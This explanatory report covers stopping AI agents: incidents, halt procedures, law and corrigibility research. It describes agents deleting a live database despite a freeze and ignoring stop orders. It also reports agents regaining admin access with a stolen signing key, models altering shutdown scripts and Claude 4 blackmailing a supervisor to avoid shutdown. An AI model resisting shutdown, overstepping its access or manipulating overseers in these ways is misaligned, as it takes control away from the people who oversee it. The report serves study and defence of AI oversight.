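It is uncertain whether either law would cover the 2026 break-ins, because both apply only to certain severe incidents. If they did, OpenAI would have met both deadlines, since it disclosed the attack publicly on July 21, a day after linking its agents to it. Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days before that disclosure. Anthropic did not discover its January break-in until August, so a report filed within 72 hours of discovery would have reached the authorities about seven months after the event.

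## What it takes to stop a running system of agents

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine won't shut them down. Even one coding agent can leave work running in several places, so "stopping" it can mean at least five different things.

### Five meanings of "stop"

Suppose the ticket company tells an agent to restore the missing apostrophes in its customers' names. At 10 p.m., a programmer notices that the agent is also adding apostrophes where they don't belong, turning Obrecht into O'Brecht. The table shows how each attempt to stop the agent can work and still leave something running.

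| What the programmer does | What ends | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the agent to stop | The agent's current run | The harness starts a new run when the next test results arrive |
| Pauses the loop | All further choices by the model | A script that the agent started keeps changing names, because it doesn't need the model |
| Kills the process | The script | At midnight, a scheduled job on another server starts a new copy of the script |
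| Withdraws the credentials | The job's access to the database | 4,000 names are already wrong, and 900 customers have received emails confirming them |
| Undoes the effects | The wrong names, once a backup has replaced them | The emails are still in customers' inboxes |

Asking an agent to stop is the only method that needs its cooperation. Kelly writes on a software vendor's blog that "an instruction is not a control." The other methods work even if the agent doesn't cooperate, but each has a limitation. For example, blocking a script from logging in doesn't delete any customer data it has already copied.

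### Stop commands that failed or came late

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit. His project was under a "code and action freeze", which meant that nothing in the live system should change, but the agent deleted the live database, including data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When questioned, the agent replied that it had violated an explicit instruction to wait for human approval (Fortune, 2025).

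An agent's account of its own motives is weak evidence, but it isn't needed to see that the freeze was only an instruction, since the agent could still run commands on the live database. Replit's chief executive said such a deletion "should never be possible." The company then separated development databases from live ones and began building a planning-only mode for the agent. Both changes protect the data whatever the model does.

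The agent also told Lemkin that he could not reverse the deletion, but he recovered the data himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covers database changes. After an incident like this, people should check the documentation or the backups before believing the agent about what can be recovered.

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent started deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, a safety researcher and alignment director at Meta. She had told the agent to suggest which emails to delete and then wait. In her own account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which a harness shortens a long conversation to make room for more, and her instruction was lost.

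Yue messaged the agent from her phone at 6:00 p.m. to ask what it was doing. At 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she ordered it to stop, but it kept issuing commands to delete emails. She ran to the computer, and the agent stopped only when she killed every process on the computer, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. By then it had deleted or archived hundreds of emails.

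The lost instruction explains why the deletions began, but not why three orders to stop didn't end them. Her account doesn't show whether the harness held her messages back until the agent finished its turn or the model read them and carried on. The agent later wrote that it remembered the instruction and had violated it, but her question had just reminded it of the instruction. In either case, she had no control on her phone that could pause the loop.

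A stop can also fail when the agent itself tries to stop. For example, a misconfigured harness kept the early version of Opus 4.6 from aborting its hacking exercise.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of agents being stopped late. OpenAI's staff could have stopped a suspicious test on June 27 but decided not to, so the first failure was a human decision. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

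The later failures were technical. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials when it took its package store offline on July 5. But by July 13, agents had obtained the key the store uses to sign administrator passes, which let them make new passes even if old ones were revoked. On July 19, agents built on a different model found that key among files left behind by the earlier attack and used it to make themselves administrators again.

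### Halting an orchestrator and its subagents

Suppose five subagents are deleting accounts from the ticket company's systems at 2 a.m. when the manager discovers that their list is wrong. The manager should first prevent new runs by switching off the timers and inboxes that wake the agents and taking away the orchestrator's ability to start subagents. Otherwise, software that helps long jobs survive crashes may treat a killed agent's process as a crash and restart it, and an orchestrator may replace a subagent that has disappeared.

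How hard it is to stop a system of agents depends on how the agents work together. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes subagents that each end after one task, so a system built from them soon stops once nothing new can start. Other systems use teams of agents that keep running and take one task after another from a shared queue. Agents can also coordinate through a shared file or database without an orchestrator, so the rest continue when one stops.

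The manager should withdraw the agents' access next, before looking for every process, because this also restrains agents that nobody has found yet. Withdrawing access is much easier if the agents have their own credentials. Anthropic gives each session of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, a temporary token with limited powers, and can revoke that token separately from the user's credentials. If the ticket company's subagents all use the same database password as the website, changing the password will also stop ticket sales.

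Now the company can end the processes, including the orchestrator, the subagents and any scripts they started. This requires a record of what each agent started. Before ending the processes, staff should save the transcripts and logs, because information held only in memory may be lost. OpenAI preserved the package store's data on July 5, which mattered because rebuilding the store wiped the agents' message board.

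The next step is to search for whatever the agents left behind, such as scheduled jobs, new accounts, copied passwords and notes to other agents. During OpenAI's clean-up, in the first hours of July 20, staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts and shut down six groups of programs that the models had created. By July 23, staff had reported that all work involving that family of models was shut down. But on July 29, they shut down another version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

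The company also needs a list of the agents' effects outside its own systems, such as emails, payments and data sent to other organisations, because other people may have to act on them. For example, if an agent has exposed a supplier's password, only the supplier can change it.

Repairs come last, because if the manager restored the deleted accounts at 2:15, a forgotten scheduled job could delete them again at 3:00. The company should also find out what went wrong before it restarts the agents. OpenAI resumed its tests in July before it fully understood what had happened.

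### When a sudden halt does harm

Suppose an agent is moving 100,000 customer records from an old database table to a new one, and someone kills it after 40,000. The website will then be missing 40,000 customers if it reads the old table, or 60,000 if it reads the new one.

Databases offer some protection through transactions, which are groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. If the process stops halfway through a transaction, the database returns to its earlier state. But a single transaction covering all 100,000 records could block ticket sales for hours, so programmers often move records in batches of, say, 1,000. A sudden halt then leaves every batch intact but the migration unfinished, and somebody has to work out whether to complete or reverse it.

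A database transaction can't cover actions in someone else's system. If an agent tells the bank to send a £300 refund and the process dies before recording it, the next agent may see an unpaid refund and send another £300.

A harness could therefore offer both a gentle stop, which lets the agent finish its current batch and record what it has done, and an immediate halt, which stops everything at once. The gentle stop is better for an agent working on the wrong customers, if its changes are easy to reverse. An immediate halt is better for one sending customer data to a stranger, because the company can repair a broken migration but can't get the data back. Withdrawing credentials can do the same harm as killing the process, because a script that loses access halfway through a batch can't clean up its partial changes.

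### 12,600 actions in 42 minutes

Agents keep acting while people work out what is happening. Suppose 30 agents each take 10 actions a minute, or 300 a minute together. If it takes 30 minutes to detect a problem, 10 to decide what to do and 2 to halt the agents, they take 12,600 actions in those 42 minutes (300 × 42). The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Change | Total delay | Actions before the halt |
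|---|---|---|
| None | 42 minutes | 12,600 |
| The halt is instant | 40 minutes | 12,000 |
| A program makes the decision instantly | 32 minutes | 9,600 |
| Detection takes 5 minutes | 17 minutes | 5,100 |
| There are 10 agents instead of 30 | 42 minutes | 4,200 |

In this example, detecting the problem sooner or running fewer agents helps far more than a faster kill switch, which barely helps. Most of the 12,600 actions would probably be harmless or easy to undo, but about 100 would be irreversible at the 0.8% rate Anthropic estimated in its February study.

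OpenAI's new targets allow a longer delay than this example. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitor flagging a problem, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. With a two-minute halt, the total delay could be up to 62 minutes, in which the 30 agents could take 18,600 actions. OpenAI is also building software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert, and it eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic for severe problems.

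When most alerts are false, a company that automatically halted its agents at every alert would lose a lot of good work and might interrupt a migration for no reason. OpenAI plans different responses for different levels of severity. The ticket company could similarly have a program block only irreversible actions after an alert, while a person decides whether to halt everything.

Being able to stop agents quickly doesn't help if no alert arrives. Axios reports that in tests described in Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6, the company's monitoring never caught half of the 40 specially designed attacks in ten trials, and caught only eight every time.

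### Limits that don't depend on the agent's judgement

Some limits apply even if nobody has noticed a problem and the agent would not stop on its own. In a March submission to NIST, the US standards agency, Anthropic (2026) divided an agent system into four layers: the model, its tools, the harness, and the environment it runs in. It argued that the harness and the environment determine how much damage a failure can do. If an agent tries to delete a database, the damage depends mostly on whether it can reach one.

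A budget is the simplest such limit. Hall (2026), in *Long-running coding agents*, recommends limits on time, tool calls, files changed and approaches tried. He treats these as signals to inspect a run, because time alone is a poor guide. An agent may be right to spend twenty minutes on a slow test, but not on switching between two incompatible designs.

Budgets also stop agents that would otherwise keep responding to each other. Anthropic describes one agent writing a finding in a shared database, a second responding to it, and the first replying, with no natural end. A time limit would end this exchange, as would a rule to stop after several rounds without new findings.

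A budget limits how much an agent does, but not how much harm it can do. An agent can email the customer list to a stranger with its first tool call. A budget may also run out in the middle of a migration. When agents start other agents, their separate budgets add up. If each of 31 agents may take 500 actions, the group may take 15,500, so the harness should also enforce one budget for the group.

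A cap on subagents has the same weakness. If every agent may start five others, three levels of delegation produce 156 agents (1 + 5 + 25 + 125), so the cap has to cover the whole system. Hall limits the number of agents that can change code at the same time to what his team can review. This slows the work, but the table above shows how much a smaller group reduces the damage before a halt.

Credentials that expire after an hour limit how long an unnoticed agent can use them. They would also cut off a three-hour migration, so harnesses often need to renew them. If renewal is automatic, expiry protects the company only once somebody stops the renewals. Expiry also fails against agents that can create their own credentials, as agents at OpenAI did. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has proposed applying the same idea to hardware, so that advanced AI chips would need valid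 authorisation to run. Versions of this technology exist, but the think tank believes they need to be much harder to circumvent.

An isolated environment restricts what an agent can reach. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent change files in its project folder and blocks network access by default. Most actions inside the sandbox no longer needed approval, which cut permission prompts by 84%. In a security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude instructions that included sending passwords to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences that rely on the user's intent detected nothing suspicious because the request came from the user, but a block on outgoing traffic would have stopped the transfer.

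Isolating an agent creates practical problems. Anthropic first ran the whole Cowork agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and programs. When the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop out of the virtual machine and used it only for running code at the agent's request. The isolation also prevented customers' security software from monitoring the agent.

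Isolation can also fail. Cowork's network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers because the product needs them. Instructions in a malicious file could therefore lead Claude to upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The filter let the upload through because the destination was on its approved list. Anthropic says the standard isolation tools held up in all its products, while the parts it had built itself caused problems. At OpenAI, the agents got out of their isolated environments through the package store, a service meant to make those environments usable.

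### Who can stop what

No single person or company controls every way of stopping an agent. The host in the table is whoever owns the computers that the agent runs on or reaches.

| Who | What they can usually do | What they usually cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| User | Send a message, press a stop button, restore their own files | Revoke company passwords or end jobs on other machines |
| Operator | Switch off timers, set budgets, revoke passwords, kill processes on its own servers, restore backups | Change the model or withdraw it from other customers |
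| Developer | Build the stop button, suspend an account, withdraw a model | End a script on a customer's server or restore the customer's data |
| Host | Switch off a machine, cut its network connection, block an account | Know what the agent's instructions were |

A developer that withdraws a model pauses every agent built on it, including those in the middle of important tasks, but scripts those agents started keep running. A host can protect its own systems without waiting for others. Hugging Face, for example, had already stopped the attack on its servers when OpenAI's staff contacted it. In the Replit case, Lemkin could give the agent orders, but Replit had to build the separation that would have protected his database.

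Some products combine several of these controls. MuleSoft, owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it.

Many products document much less. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agent products as of the end of 2025. Twenty documented a way to pause or stop the agent. Four documented none, although their agents run by themselves: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, customers could only stop all their agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Users of two of the five browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, could not easily step in until the task was finished. Only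 nine of the 30 documented a sandbox or virtual machine.

Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and did not test the products, so some products may have undocumented stop buttons, and some documented buttons may only pause the loop. The products may also have changed during 2026.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state", according to the text published by the European Commission. A button that leaves a database half migrated might not meet that requirement. The developer can build the procedure into the system or specify one for the operator to put in place. The requirement applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so the procedure can differ between systems.

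These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Data Protection Report (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices. The delay gives standards bodies time to finish their work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes standards for testing human oversight as still under development.

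High-risk stand-alone systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. The ticket company's agent for deleting old accounts would probably not count, but an agent that screened its job applicants probably would. The article mentions the power to override or reverse a system's output, but does not specifically cover scheduled jobs or passwords that an agent leaves behind.

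Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market, as The Next Web (2026) reports. That could cut off many agents at once, but it is a slow way to stop a single agent that is deleting accounts.

The United States has no general requirement that AI companies keep a way to shut their systems down, according to an article published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Lieu's proposed Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Ignoring an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. But TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* notes that the bill generally excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face,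 which helped prompt the bill, might therefore not have qualified for a shutdown order.

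## Whether an agent has a reason to let itself be stopped

Kill switches, budgets and expiring passwords work best on an agent that isn't trying to get around them. An agent might try simply because it can't finish its task once someone has stopped it.

Suppose the ticket company's agent always picks the plan with the highest expected score, and it scores 100 for deleting the inactive accounts by morning. It thinks there is a 10% chance that the manager will stop it during the night, so its expected score is 90 if it carries on normally. If it could first copy itself to a server the manager doesn't know about, losing 2 points for doing so, it would be sure to finish and would score 98. The agent would choose the second plan for the higher score, even if it had no fear of death. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's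 version of the point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The same reasoning applies to almost any task.

The argument holds only if the agent realises that someone may stop it, has a way to prevent this, and cares about little besides the task. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) disputes the last condition. If the agent also lost 20 points for evading the manager, the secret copy would be worth only 78 points, and the agent would carry on normally. So whether an agent avoids shutdown depends on everything it values and how much it values each thing.

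Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to show that training will usually produce the wrong weights. Many different sets of goals would lead to equally good behaviour in training. For each set that favours shutting down in some new situation, they can construct others that favour carrying on, and they can construct more of them when there are more ways to carry on. Their conclusion follows if training is equally likely to produce any of these sets. Thorstad finds that assumption implausible because models generalise from experience. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never encountered one.

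### Five conditions for a shutdown button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term "corrigible" to the field for an agent that accepts correction. Such an agent tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive the people in charge, and it tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It also preserves people's ability to correct it, even when it rewrites itself or creates new agents.

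They then studied a simpler case, an agent with a shutdown button, and looked for a way of scoring outcomes that would meet five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It has an incentive to create other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

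An orchestrator that stops on command but leaves five unstoppable subagents deleting accounts meets the first condition and fails the fourth.

The second and third conditions are hard to meet together. If finishing the job scores 100 and shutting down scores 10, the agent gains by blocking the shutdown button. If shutting down scores 200, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. The natural fix is to compensate the agent when someone presses the button, giving it exactly the score it would have expected otherwise. It then has no reason to give up any of its score to change the chance of a press.

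But the agent also has no reason to make its subagents stoppable if doing so lowers its score. Suppose a stop function slows the job slightly and reduces the agent's expected score from 100 points to 99. Because of the compensation, those figures are the same whether or not anyone presses the button. The agent therefore leaves the function out, however much damage the subagents might do after a shutdown command.

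Compensation can also give the agent a reason to press its own button. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the agent scores 10, so the compensation would give it 10 after tails as well. Soares and colleagues concluded that no known method met all five conditions. Ten years later, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) still found that researchers had made little progress in defining goals that are both useful and corrigible.

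### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried a different approach, in which the agent is unsure what people want. In their game, a robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's goal is the best outcome for the person, but only the person knows U.

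A robot that acts immediately can expect E[U], the average of U over all the possibilities it considers. If it waits, a rational person allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative, so the result is whichever is larger, U or 0. Its average is E[max(U, 0)]. For every possible U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so the same must be true of the averages:

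E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose deleting the accounts is worth +10 if the agent has understood the manager correctly and −30 if it hasn't. The table compares an agent that is 80% sure with one that is 99% sure.

| | 80% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
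| Act without waiting | 2 | 9.6 |
| Defer to a manager who never errs | 8 | 9.9 |
| Defer to a manager who errs 5% of the time | 7.3 | 9.39 |

For the less confident agent, acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Deferring to a perfect manager is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the manager prevents the loss. A manager who makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, in either direction, blocks some good deletions and allows some bad ones, which reduces the value to 7.3. This agent would defer even to a manager who erred 40% of the time.

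The confident agent gains only 0.3 points by deferring to a perfect manager, and it does better by acting on its own than by deferring to the manager who errs 5% of the time. With the manager who errs, acting becomes the better choice above about 98.3% confidence. Nearly all the difference between the two managers comes from good work stopped by mistake, which lowers the confident agent's average result by about 0.5 points. Mistaken approvals lower it by less than 0.02.

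So this reason for accepting oversight weakens as a model improves, if the model becomes surer of its judgement and people's judgement doesn't improve. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds, relatedly, that when people don't always choose rationally, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. Developers can't simply make an agent as unsure as possible, because an agent with no idea what people want is useless.

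One could object that the confident agent is right to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. If the ticket company's agent really is right 99% of the time, the manager gains an average of 0.21 points per job when the agent doesn't wait.

But the manager has to trust the agent's 99% confidence. If the agent is really right only 80% of the time, acting alone gives the manager 2 points instead of 7.3. That loss of 5.3 points is much larger than the 0.21 gained when the confidence is justified, so a designer who sees more than about a 4% chance of such overconfidence should want the agent to defer, whatever the agent calculates. As models improve, the case for letting them act alone gets stronger, but only if somebody measures how often their confidence is justified.

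Uncertainty also can't correct a mistake in how the agent learns what people want. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction. The agent might be very unsure which drugs satisfy people most, and try to find out, but it would still resist attempts to stop it from drugging them. The game also leaves out other ways for the robot to learn U. If the robot could find out U by itself, it might disable the switch first, investigate, and then decide.

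### Robots that learn from interruptions

An agent can learn to avoid shutdown by trial and error, without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for carrying boxes is therefore 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather have it carry boxes.

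Whether the robot learns this lesson depends on its learning method. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a forced change in the robot's own behaviour, as if it had chosen to stop. They compare two standard methods that estimate an action's value from its immediate reward plus the value of what comes next. Q-learning calculates that next value from the best available action, whatever the robot actually does. Going outside keeps its high value because the best next action is still to carry a box. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes, including forced stops, so its estimate of the value of going outside falls. A small change to Sarsa fixes this by using the action the robot would have chosen if it had not been interrupted.

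The proofs for these two methods assume that the world has a limited number of situations and that the robot keeps trying every action in each one. Interruptions can't be certain from the start, or the robot would never explore what lies beyond them. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have given the robot the correct rewards. If they have, the robot has nothing to learn from an interruption, and forgetting the rain is the right response. But if the manager stops an agent because it has misread "inactive", the agent should learn from the stop, because otherwise it would make the same deletions the next night.

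"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open whether every learning method can easily be made safe to interrupt. Its example of a doubtful case is policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers mostly use methods of this kind when they train language models by reinforcement learning, so the reassuring result for Q-learning doesn't automatically apply to those models.

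### Proofs and what they assume

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. Most of the conditions describe consistent preferences and sensible planning. For example, an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. The most important condition is that the agent cares only about what happens after it tampers with the button, not about the tampering itself. More patient agents will give up more to tamper, because they place more value on what they could do later.

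Thorstad disputes that condition with the example of his dog, which wants to eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent could similarly prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is also evidence that something is wrong, which may change what the agent expects to happen if it continues. Thornley thinks it would be hard to train a dependable aversion to tampering. Thorstad replies that agents need this training only if they would otherwise be willing to ignore an urgent request, and that this assumption needs its own argument.

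Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between runs of the same length. It prefers a good ten-hour run to a bad one, but has no preference between a ten-hour run and a two-hour run. Thornley (2025) argues that it would plan sensibly for being stopped at midnight and for being stopped at six, and would use no resources to make either more likely. A copy of the agent would share this neutrality, though a subagent built on a different model might not.

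Cullen and colleagues have trained simple agents to behave roughly like this in small grid games, and Thorstad uses one of the games to show the drawback. A run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it to collect more coins, whereas a neutral one presses it only about half the time, however many coins it could gain. At the ticket company, such an agent might not renew a password that would expire halfway through a migration. The company could give that job to the harness, but then the company would have to think of every such case in advance.

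Two other proposals put obedience ahead of the task. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) adds a safety layer that removes the agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals, and proves that the layer works in a large class of simulated worlds. These worlds must be "non-hostile", because strong enough outside forces could break the layer. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives the agent several separate goals in strict order, with deferring to people and keeping the off switch working ranked above the task. No amount of success at the task can then make up for disabling the switch. The guarantee extends to agents that create other agents, but it depends on training each goal into the agent accurately enough, which is the hard part for a language model.

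### Maths problems and a shutdown script

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the best-known experiment on whether real models resist shutdown. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems, and each model ran a command to fetch each problem. Partway through, each model received a warning that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to go on answering problems anyway, for instance by altering the script.

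According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models tested, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. The original instructions did not tell them to allow it. When the user's message told them to, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the researchers told it to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2% when they told it that the shutdown outranked "literally any other instruction".

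*The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that models also resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message.

Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied 7% of the time under the original instructions, 84% when warned that it must allow a shutdown, and 100% when told that the shutdown took priority and how to comply. It still complied every time when told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. It also complied every time when the shutdown came after it had finished the maths.

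Those last two results are evidence against self-preservation as the explanation. A model that wanted to survive should have resisted more when threatened with deletion, and it would have had no reason to accept shutdown just because the maths was finished. Palisade's researchers also think the models were mainly trying to complete their task. The DeepMind team gives more weight to confusion, because the models had two conflicting instructions and sometimes reasoned about whether getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle. Confusion explains Grok 4's behaviour less well, because it mostly resisted even after the conflict had been made explicit.

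The argument about coffee doesn't assume a survival instinct, so evidence that models resist shutdown in order to finish a task supports it. The more important disagreement is about the remedy. If a model reliably obeys an instruction to put shutdown first, developers can include that instruction everywhere. Sceptics reply that the instruction covers only one of the ways a model could interfere with people's control, and that nobody can list them all.

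### Sixty-three thousand requests to stop

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (*ShutdownMod*, 2026) tested newer models in more ordinary circumstances. They took recordings of agents doing programming tasks, inserted at some point a request to stop, and gave the recording to a model to continue. They used six different requests, such as "Stop now, please" and a notice that the task had been cancelled. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models.

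Models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in recordings of real developers' sessions. The table gives results for the second set, which consists of command-line tasks. The last column shows how often models obeyed a fake request hidden in a file or database they were reading, when they had no way to check signatures.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Fake requests obeyed, out of 32 |
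|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

If stop requests are unsigned, an attacker can easily halt a model that obeys all of them, but a model that ignores suspicious ones may also ignore its operator. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of genuine requests when it had no signature check, and none when it had one. The check may not account for the whole improvement, because in the tests that included it, the model also received an explanation of how to stop.

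Some models kept working after confirming the signature, which accounted for 61% of the failures to stop in the real developers' sessions. Kimi K3 postponed one shutdown because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. When it was ordered to stop in a different request because it had used 95% of its budget, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In 18.5% of the failures in the real developers' sessions, the model was confused, agreeing to stop but choosing the option to postpone.

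Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether Claude 4 would try to prevent a shutdown. It gave Claude fictional emails revealing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Models may also act to preserve each other, as they did in a University of California study that Fortune reported on in April 2026.

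All these scenarios are artificial, and the models may have recognised them as tests. *The Law of Stop* notes that nobody knows how often agents resist shutdown in real use.

### Where the theory fits language models

The theory describes a planner that maximises one fixed score. A language model first learns to continue text that people have written, then goes through further training that rewards it for following instructions and completing tasks. It has no single score that determines how it responds when someone asks it to stop.

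Some of the evidence nevertheless seems to fit the theory. In all three sets of recordings from the tests by Biyani and colleagues, agents failed to stop least often when notified that their task had been cancelled. Cancellation removes the point of finishing, so an agent that cares about finishing has little reason to continue. Similarly, the agents that killed rival agents' programs in Anthropic's experiment had their own tasks to protect.

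Other results don't fit a maximiser at all. In the developers' sessions, models failed to stop 2.7% of the time when told "Stop now, please" and only 0.4% of the time when the request mentioned a human overseer, although obeying either request would leave the task equally unfinished. GPT-5 resisted in most runs, but in none once a single sentence was added. The early version of Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to abort its own hacking exercise.

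Language models therefore seem to have a tendency to finish tasks, which competes with their tendency to follow instructions. For now, an operator can usually get an agent to let itself be stopped by clearly telling it that stopping takes priority over the task, provided the agent doesn't lose that instruction, as Summer Yue's did.

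## Whether newer models stop, ask and defer more than older ones

An operator who has to tell every agent that stopping takes priority might hope that the next model will not need the instruction. A researcher can test this by giving an older and a newer model the same job and recording separately how much of it each one finishes and whether it stops where it should.

Researchers need to measure both whether an agent stops when approval is missing and whether it goes ahead once approval is given. Suppose a ticket company's written procedure requires the finance team to sign off before anyone deletes 50 particular accounts, and finance hasn't done so. An agent that can't work the deletion tool will leave those accounts alone, and so will an agent that refuses to delete anything, so leaving them alone doesn't show that an agent is following the procedure. The researcher therefore also needs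 a version of the job in which finance has approved the deletions, because a good agent would then delete the accounts and the other two still wouldn't.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 97 workplace scenarios with matching versions of this kind. One small model, gpt-oss-20b, often used none of its work tools, so some of its apparent obedience was just failure to do the job.

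Comparing older and newer models also requires keeping the harness the same. When a rule appeared only in an internal document, agents broke it in 32.2% of runs. That rose to 43.6% when the harness included instructions to keep going until the job was done and restarted agents that stopped early. When the user stated the same rule, the rates were only 4.7% and 8.5%. A newer model could therefore look worse than an older one just because its harness has stronger instructions to continue or its rules are in a different place.

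### Three agents, three languages

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which several generations of Claude did the same job. Researchers told three copies of one model, each on its own virtual machine, to rewrite the same Python program, which ran on a fourth machine. One copy had to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript, so they could not all succeed. None of them knew about the others at first. A careful programmer would have found out why the code kept changing and asked someone which language to use. Each model did 120 four-hour runs.

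With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs, blocked one another's accounts and disguised their own work. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four types: force, where one agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one refused to continue; truce, where all three agreed on a way to end the conflict; and no settlement.

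Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't settle. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours, and 98% of Mythos 5's runs ended in a truce.

The Mythos models often began by locking the other agents out, and in some runs they later restored access and made peace. Anthropic counts those runs as truces despite the initial attack, but warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. In one run, Mythos Preview considered revoking the other agents' access and noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". If a lockout had interrupted other agents while they were paying refunds, a later truce would not have undone the damage.

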